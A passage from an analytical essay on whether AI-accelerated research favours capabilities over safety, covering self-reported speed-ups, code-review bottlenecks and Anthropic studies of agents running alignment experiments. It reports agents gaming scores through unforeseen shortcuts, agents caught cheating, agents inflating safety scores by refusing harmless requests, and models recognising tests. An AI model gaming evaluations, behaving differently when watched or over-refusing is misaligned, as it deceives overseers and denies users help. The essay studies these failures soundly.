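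Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The acceleration is also clearest in models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that nothing had changed except for a single jump at Mythos.

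### Why staff report 12 and the benchmarks show 2

Amdahl's law offers one way to reconcile these numbers. If AI makes people 12 times faster at the work it helps with, but the whole field moves only twice as fast, then about 45% of the work isn't speeding up. If AI makes people only 4 times faster at the work it helps with, that share is a third. Both shares are far above the 2% that the last section assumed for checking, so something else, such as waiting for computing power or deciding what to try, would have to be slowing capabilities research. In that case, capabilities research would be past the break-even point, and safety research would keep up unless it had to wait for the same things.

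Alternatively, staff may be overestimating badly. If only 2% of capabilities research resists acceleration, a doubled pace means that AI has made the rest only about twice as fast. In the model, safety research would then run at 1.7 times its old pace and capabilities research at 2 times, which is a small gap. This calculation is crude because benchmark scores don't rise in proportion to research effort. Under either reading, though, the speed-ups so far have not caused the large gap that the claim predicts. Whether they will depends on how much further capabilities research accelerates.

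### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues set out to calculate when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, even if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power. The lead author works at METR, and the paper came out in September, before METR published its assessment. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort that finds better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

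(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. The paper estimates the first at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. It estimates the third at about 6.5, based on how Epoch Capabilities Index scores rise with training compute. The second must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

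They found almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to productivity, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If staff had become 4 times as productive since then, as Anthropic's employees reported, each point would have added about 9%. That is below the threshold, even though they think the figure of 4 is very likely too high. But they expect each point to add more over time, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

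The later self-reports give more reason to doubt that estimate. At 15% per point, productivity doubles every five points. If Anthropic's newest internal model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, the doubling that staff reported between the two would meet the condition. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because staff were estimating their own output and human labour is only one input to research.

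The authors also describe a "growth spurt", an acceleration that runs out. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing power to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55, and no further improvement to that step can bring the total below 50. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other step. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

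METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Is capabilities work easier to check?

Lermen argues that automation will favour capabilities research because its results are easier to score. Benchmarks in coding, mathematics and reasoning give an automated researcher a score to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best public score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Many tasks in these benchmarks also have known answers, so a developer can reward a model for correct answers during training without human judges.

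Alignment has few such scores. Researchers struggle to define honesty or willingness to accept correction precisely enough to measure them. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview during testing and found signs of this recognition in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Suppressing the internal signal made misbehaviour modestly more common. Lermen adds that alignment researchers face conceptual questions that capabilities researchers don't, such as what a system should do when the people instructing it disagree.

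Revenue, the ultimate test of capabilities according to the commenter on Carlsmith's essay, arrives months after the research and reflects thousands of changes at once, so researchers can't use it to judge whether a particular experiment worked. But a mistaken capabilities result tends to come to light eventually, when the next model disappoints, while a mistaken safety result may go unnoticed until the system has done harm.

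Capabilities researchers rely on benchmarks in their daily work, but METR's study shows that these can require a lot of judgement. The same kind of score gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for the whole industry, and METR could not tell which explanation for the gap was right. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. So although it is easy to score one faster piece of training code, measuring the overall pace of capabilities research requires difficult judgement.

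The asymmetry therefore seems to hold for well-specified work, which is also the only work that METR's headline estimate covers. Models might become much better at optimising algorithms, writing code and proving theorems without improving as much at messier tasks, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow progress. If so, capabilities research as a whole is speeding up by less than the benchmarks suggest. That is only partly reassuring, because a narrow skill can be dangerous, as Mythos's reported strength in cyber-attacks shows.

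### Computing power and human direction

Capabilities research has limits of its own, and Cunningham and colleagues make the most detailed case for them. Better algorithms have historically come with larger training runs, and may need them. As an extreme illustration, they suppose that a model's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, and raising A further has no effect. Experiments use more compute than final training runs. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. They also point to diminishing returns from improving any one algorithm, possible shortages of good training data, and local opposition that cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

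In August, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved enough of it to other models to make up about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had other experiments ready to run. Anthropic likewise reports having far more ideas and initiatives than it can pursue. Faster AI researchers may add to that backlog without advancing the whole field at the same rate, and people still have to choose which ideas to pursue first.

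In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research compute to safety work. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports the company's caveat that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model. Safety's share of AI-driven research was about 12%. If both figures use the same definitions, the share of safety compute that went to AI-driven work was about twice the share for research compute overall. Agents were evidently doing a good deal of safety work, although the figures don't show whether anyone had time to check it.

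*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate, but accepts that shortages of computing power and difficulty fitting AI into existing work could slow research of every kind. Its main criticism is that nobody has the data to compare safety with capabilities research. It recommends that companies test AI systems on safety and capabilities tasks separately, and ask staff in both areas how much AI helps them. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR have not separated the two in any of the speed-up figures they have made public. Anthropic already polls its research teams, so it could easily start by publishing the answers of safety staff separately.

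## AI-written code and its human reviewers

Software currently offers the most detailed evidence of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it, because development platforms record who proposed each change, who reviewed it and when the team accepted it. These records are usually organized by pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the shared code.

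Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines and ignores their quality, but lines are a fair measure of reviewers' workload. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need a whole working day to read eight times as much at the same speed. The company's review bottleneck comes from this load, although Anthropic gives no figures for how long changes wait for review.

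An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated reviewer adds something. But the test covered only bugs that people missed, so it doesn't show how many of the bugs people catch the reviewer would also catch, or how many false alarms it would raise. The result therefore supports adding an AI reviewer more than it supports removing the human one.

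### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), uses a mid-sized software firm's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The firm did not limit its staff's use of AI coding tools.

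Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would mislead. He and colleagues used a method called staggered difference-in-differences. It compares each developer's output with that same developer's earlier output, then removes the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output has grown 1.5 times and the colleagues' 1.1 times, so the method credits AI with a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36. The word "staggered" refers to the fact that people started in different months. As a regression, the stricter version of the model is

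log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of that month + β × (1 if using AI, 0 if not)

and AI multiplies output by e^β. This measures the effect of AI only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat in the months before they adopted, which supports the assumption, but the method can't rule out that eager developers changed other habits in the very month they started.

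Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use. At the level of use in April 2026, output was about 1.5 times what it would have been without AI. Pull requests per active developer rose by more than that, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, but part of the increase was a company-wide trend that the method doesn't attribute to AI. Two stricter estimators gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these understate an effect that grows with use. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

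### Where the reviewing went

The company's figures track code review as AI use spread, but they are simple counts and don't show how much of the change AI caused. By the end of the period, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had risen 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of developers reviewing them had risen only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a substantive human review, meaning one with at least one written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. At both the start and the end of the period, a person approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

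Falling percentages give the impression that people reviewed less. In fact they reviewed more, but nowhere near enough to keep up. Applying He and colleagues' percentages to the growth in volume gives these approximate numbers:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
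| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Commented reviews grew by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Visible scrutiny per person therefore barely changed, even though the company gave its staff every AI tool they wanted. This fits the assumption that checking capacity is fixed in the short run. The measure is crude, since a one-word comment counts as substantive and a silent approval may follow an hour of careful reading. But it's hard to see why careful silent reading would have doubled while commenting stayed level.

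At this company, work first queued up and then increasingly went ahead without human checks. During 2025, the slowest tenth of its changes took longer and longer to get from first commit to merge, and at the peak they took at least about 66 hours. The delays shrank in early 2026 because the company sent more changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of to people. Changes that received a substantive human review stayed slow. The slowest tenth of those took at least 114 hours at the peak and at least about 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merge, although they went through no more rounds of revision.

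Human capacity therefore limited the company's pace only while the company required human review. This resembles Carlsmith's arrangement in which research doesn't wait for its checkers. It matters for comparing safety and capabilities research because human capacity will stop limiting a field that can safely drop human checks, whatever the field's formal share of checking work. Otherwise, the field will either slow down or take risks.

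Other firms appear to have gained less from AI. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, found that it brought 30% more code but no significant rise in completed software (reported in Hale 2026, *AI agents are great at writing new code*). Review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. An updated version of their paper draws on 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms (reported in Woodruff 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). These results would be consistent with He and colleagues' if people still reviewed the extra code at most firms. The extra code may also have been less valuable than the rest, and He and colleagues consider their own company close to a best case.

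*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the finding that review capacity is the biggest bottleneck.

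### Scrutiny in open-source projects

Open-source software offers a wider view because its review history is public. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper that mainly proposes audits of whether research staff understand their own work. They found that human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of changed code in early 2024, before coding agents were common. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for changes with detectable AI use (36% of the early level) and 1.82 for other changes (46%).

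Most of the decline in comments per line comes from the growth in the average change, from about 370 lines to about 600, or about 770 with AI. Their tables also show that comments per reviewed change fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to about 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not AI had visibly helped to write the change. Reviewers who leave only a quarter fewer comments on a much bigger change are probably reading each line less closely. But some of the extra lines may need little reading, because the count includes generated files and code copied from elsewhere.

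Bodkin and colleagues also point out that their method finds AI use only when it leaves a trace, such as a note that a coding tool adds automatically, so the 17% of pull requests it identified in the second quarter of 2026 is a minimum. Some of the "other" changes must therefore contain AI-written code too, which may be why both groups declined. People still reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use throughout the period. The share was usually about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. Bodkin and colleagues say the fall in comments suggests reduced attention, but that such measures can't prove that anyone understands the code less.

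Bodkin and colleagues also tracked 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed about 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so much of the drop came from newer or less active projects. They picked the accounts by volume alone, so the study doesn't establish that AI wrote the code.

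Studies disagree about whether people are paying more or less attention to code written by autonomous agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories. Its counts imply that a person took part in a recorded review of only about one in six, though maintainers may look at a change without leaving a trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human-written changes.

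*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) compares the early and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and their inline comments fell by 22%, while reviews took several times longer to arrive. The shift remained after Yu controlled for calendar time, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period, which both count against the explanation that agents simply improved. Yu concludes that reviewers under a growing workload had got into the habit of approving. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as the opposite of their own result, but the two studies measure different things. They could both be right if more agent-written changes now get a review and each review is lighter.

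The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In data that Agarwal and colleagues cite, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had launched the agent, while the comparable self-review figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The same ambiguity would affect any attempt to measure how well people check AI-run research, because a scientist who directs an agent's experiment and then reads its report is partly reviewing their own work.

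The trends may be sharper inside leading AI companies than in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. They also cite a July post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in which he placed Anthropic on the third of four steps towards AI-run development and moving towards the last. On the third step, automated reviews and controls on agents' inputs guard the code, and people intervene only for exceptions. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people close to the work.

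### What flat revert rates mean

If human reviewers at He and colleagues' company had been catching serious faults, more of those faults should have got through when they reviewed a smaller share of changes. Teams often undo a faulty change with another change, called a revert, but the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. Compared with other changes, AI-written changes were also no more likely to be followed by a bug fix, rather than a new feature, from the same author. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, neither distinguishable from zero.

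One explanation is that much of the human review was unnecessary. Even before the surge, people approved about half of all changes without comment, and many of those approvals were plausibly a formality. Automated tests catch many faults before a reviewer looks, and the AI reviewer may catch others. AI-written code may also have become good enough to need less checking. Many staff at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, although they didn't all agree. If much of the review was unnecessary, the company lost little by saving its reviewers' time, and counting unreviewed changes exaggerates the danger.

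The other explanation is that reverts miss damage that takes time to appear. Code can work today and still be hard to change next year because it is needlessly complicated or because nobody on the team understands it. Review teaches colleagues how a system works, and two weeks of bug-fix data can't show the loss of that knowledge. Earlier research that Bodkin and colleagues cite found that projects where more people took part in review had fewer defects after release. A team that reads less of its code may also notice fewer faults, which would keep the revert rate low even if the code were no better.

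The company's numbers are consistent with this. At the April 2026 level of AI use, developers were producing 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they otherwise would have, compared with 2.1 times as many new features and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes might address old faults that nobody had had time for. At Anthropic in April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 such fixes, which an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Or the extra fixes might repair new faults in AI-written code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they didn't have the company's issue tracker. The company may also have applied its AI label to safer changes. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out downsides.

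Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. An earlier study by He and others found that adopting the coding tool Cursor temporarily sped up open-source projects but made their code more complex for longer. A controlled experiment, however, found no disadvantage for developers who later had to build on code that others had written with AI help. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, found that teams merged 45% of the agent-written changes reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. It also examined 98 of the unmerged changes that only AI had reviewed, and for most of them, fewer than a third of the AI reviewer's comments were useful. These results count against replacing human reviewers with the AI tools of that time, though the gap in merge rates may also reflect people choosing to review changes they already wanted to merge.

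The first explanation seems more likely for faults that show up within days, where the evidence is strongest. The evidence doesn't settle the question for slower damage. A company could find out by exempting a random sample of low-risk changes from human review, then comparing the incidents and repair costs of the exempted and reviewed changes over a year or two. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't answer the question, because the models, the staff and the review rules all change at once.

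### What safety research would have to do without

The company was able to drop much of its human review partly because software has other protections. Many of these protections are absent or much weaker in safety research, especially in the conceptual work that people find hardest to judge.

Tests are the most familiar automated check on code. A developer writes down what a program should do, and a computer checks every proposed change against that list in minutes, no matter who wrote it or how many changes arrive. Running the tests takes almost no human time. No such list exists for checking whether a safety case has missed a way that a model could cause harm. Researchers can write tests for a model's behaviour, but a model, unlike ordinary software, can recognise a test.

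Safety researchers write a lot of code, and tests help them check it. But a bug in research code often produces a wrong number instead of a crash. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional program that scores experiments automatically. When a run stops early, the program fills in its missing results with the median from the completed runs, so an unfinished run can beat a finished one and be passed on to other teams. The code passes its tests, and a person has reviewed every pull request. The team learns of the problem only when an auditor asks a follow-up question that its members can't answer. A safety team might likewise report that a model had passed a check that the model never completed.

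Software teams can also revert a faulty change, sometimes within minutes, so a company can let some faults through and still benefit overall. Withdrawing a safety result is much harder once people have acted on it. If researchers recommend a training method and the developer uses it for the next model, correcting the method may mean training that model again. Other findings may also depend on the original result, and some harm can't be undone.

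Finally, software gets constant feedback from use. Customers complain when a page fails to load, monitoring tools raise alarms when errors rise, and engineers can often trace the fault to a particular recent change. This feedback gave Anthropic a record of past incidents, which it could trace to the bugs that caused them and use to test its AI reviewer. Deployed models give safety researchers some feedback too, for example when users report that a model lied to them. But the failures that matter most may appear only in a more capable model, or only when a model has a real opportunity to cause harm. Safety research therefore has no long record of errors that got past its reviewers, so it is hard to know which human checks it could safely drop.

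## Alignment experiments by AI agents, judged by a score

Safety researchers can avoid checking every result by hand if they give AI agents a number to improve, as capabilities researchers often do. Anthropic published two studies of this approach in 2026. In both, agents proposed training methods, ran the experiments and sent the results to a separate program for scoring. Their best methods scored higher than those of human researchers. On this evidence, agents can greatly speed up part of alignment research, but their success depends heavily on the people who design the score.

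### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. To study a version of that problem now, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, many of which are wrong. A good training method draws out what the strong model already knows instead of teaching it to copy the weak model's mistakes.

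The performance gap recovered measures how well a method does this:

(student trained by the weak teacher − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on test questions. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of them right and the student would get 80% right after training on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25. A score of 0 means the student does only as well as its teacher, and a score of 1 means the student does as well after learning from the weak teacher as it would after training on correct answers.

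The study's teacher model had half a billion parameters and its student model had four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best method scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others and a server that scored every submission. Within five days, after a total of 800 hours of agent time, their best method scored 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000.

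The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the training data. Agents without these hints soon settled on the same few ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline. A detailed workflow made the agents do worse. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people had played, which leaves out their work on the score.

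### Checking the 0.97

Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and tried to remove any patterns in the data that would reveal them, but the agents found other patterns. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer every time. On a coding task, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs to find out. These methods scored well without using the teacher, so they would not help anyone supervise a more capable AI. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the offending entries and ran the main experiment on the chat data, which was harder to game.

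The agents could also submit as many methods as they liked, so the test questions partly served as practice questions. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

A better test is whether the methods work on data the agents had not used. The researchers applied two leading methods from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths and made the student worse at coding.

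The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the training data accordingly. It improved the model by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes this idea as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78. The trial did not include the 0.97 method, so a headline in The Decoder saying that the results had vanished in production is fair only for the one idea tested. The researchers also suspect that their technique for reading the large model's preferences was too crude. Nobody has shown whether the best method works on a production model.

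Wen and colleagues say that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. This fits the principle that checking is easier than producing, which Leike, a co-author, has long defended. The methods were still fairly easy to follow. One, for example, kept the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for high scores will eventually find methods that people struggle to verify, and suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

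### Ten failures and a leaderboard

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known ways that models misbehave, including deception (saying, under pressure, something the model knows to be false), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in the data the model is processing). For each failure, they picked an open model of two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. The agents had to find a training method that reduced the failure.

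Four AI agents first surveyed the research literature. Then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model. The agents could read one another's results on a shared leaderboard before trying again. In all, they proposed 1,601 methods.

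Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, while the ordinary average is 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others. This rewards methods that improve the behaviour in general over ones that suit a single test.

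The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but this check was loose. All ten winning models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They passed because the tests were too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception, with results for other failures ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success rather than doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues then ran tests that the agents had not optimised for. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, including one 4.5 times the size for deception.

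The last test was a separate behavioural audit using a tool called Petri. An AI auditor invents a scenario meant to provoke the failure and converses with the model, then an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. This is the cleanest test because nobody used it to choose which methods to report, although it relies on the judgement of another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen and colleagues also excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) because a monitor had caught the agents cheating while working on them.

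### Agents against experienced researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained a model with it and scored the result. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

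The agents had some large advantages over the researchers. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts per failure. Scoring by geometric mean also put first attempts at a severe disadvantage, since an idea that missed one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. For deception, Anthropic published a chart in which the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but it compares the agents' best method, averaged over several runs, with the average human idea. Against the best human idea, the agents' advantage was only 20%. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

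Thirty new groups of agents started from a human idea and did no better than thirty groups that chose their own direction. The agents therefore don't seem to lack good starting ideas on this kind of problem. However, every group had read the same literature, much of it written by people.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, not counting the graphics processors. In the weak-to-strong study, though, agents were not obviously cheaper. At $150 an hour, two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, almost as much as the agents' $18,000. But the agents tried far more ideas and got a much better score.

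### What people still did

People did the following work in the two studies:

| Human task | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Picked a problem with a single objective measure of success | Picked ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, and models that still showed them |
| Writing the score | Built three datasets and tried to remove giveaway patterns | Selected three to five benchmarks per failure and set the rules for combining them |
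| Checking that the score was valid | Found and disqualified methods that ignored the teacher | Read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark, and added hidden tests and an audit |
| Checking the results | Worked out how the methods functioned and tried some on other data and on Sonnet 4 | Chose the tests for the winning methods and left most of the reading to AI monitors |
| Human hours reported | Two people for seven days, on the human baseline | Up to eight hours for each of 30 ideas, on the human baseline |

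The only human hours either team reported went into the baseline the agents had to beat. Neither team reported how long people spent designing the score or checking the results, which would show whether human checking capacity limited the work. Anthropic could easily record these hours in its next study.

A rough calculation suggests that people saved a lot of time in the second study. Validating three to five benchmarks for each of ten failures, with 25 examples and 25 responses per benchmark, means reading 1,500 to 2,500 items, many of them short, or about one for each method the agents proposed. Reading all 1,601 of the agents' short papers, at an hour each, would have taken one person 40 working weeks. People would still have had to rerun the experiments to know whether the methods worked.

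### When the score and the property come apart

People can check a score without knowing much about safety. They can rerun the evaluation, repeat the training with different random seeds and confirm that the agent had no access to the test data. Software can do most of this. Checking that the score measures safety is much harder. Someone has to read what the model wrote, decide whether the benchmark provokes the behaviour in question and think of ways the score could rise for the wrong reasons. In the weak-to-strong study, the shortcuts on maths and coding earned genuine high scores, so rerunning the evaluation would only have confirmed those scores.

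Chen and colleagues tested how far scores can mislead by having a group of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark to improve. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the benchmark that the main experiment used as its hidden test. But it closed only 2.0% on a third benchmark, and on a fourth it made the model worse. A researcher who relied on the hidden test alone would have concluded that the method worked in general. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), three groups of agents each improved on their own benchmark, but on average their best methods made almost no difference on the benchmarks they had not optimised for.

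The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests. In one week-long run, 12 agents worked on all ten areas of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring model got 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 were for refusing too much. Chen and colleagues had expected this shortcut and built in a check for it. Without that check, the agents would have delivered an unhelpful model with a much better safety score.

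The audit gives a more direct comparison, because Chen and colleagues used it to rate methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The results differed sharply between the two failures they examined:

| Failure | Gap closed by the winning method | Audit rating before training | Audit rating of a mid-table method | Audit rating of the winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
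| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

For prompt injection, the winning method closed 86% of the gap between the model's original audit rating and the safest possible rating of 1, which is close to what its benchmark score would suggest. For deception, the winning method closed only 28% of the gap, although its benchmark score was slightly higher. Moving from the middle of the deception leaderboard to the top didn't improve the audit rating at all. Researchers could not have told from the benchmark scores alone that one was more reliable than the other.

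This evidence is thin, since it covers only four methods for each of two failures, and audit ratings and benchmark scores use different scales. Chen and colleagues also suggest that such small models may be unable to become much safer without losing ability, in which case the benchmarks are not the problem. Even so, the comparison is useful because a laboratory could run it for every failure and focus its staff's time on the cases where the score and the audit conflict.

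An audit can serve as an independent test only if it stays separate from the score. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. This setup is closer to what developers will eventually need, because a weaker system was improving a stronger one. But the audit was the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it was no longer independent.

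### One human decision for thousands of runs

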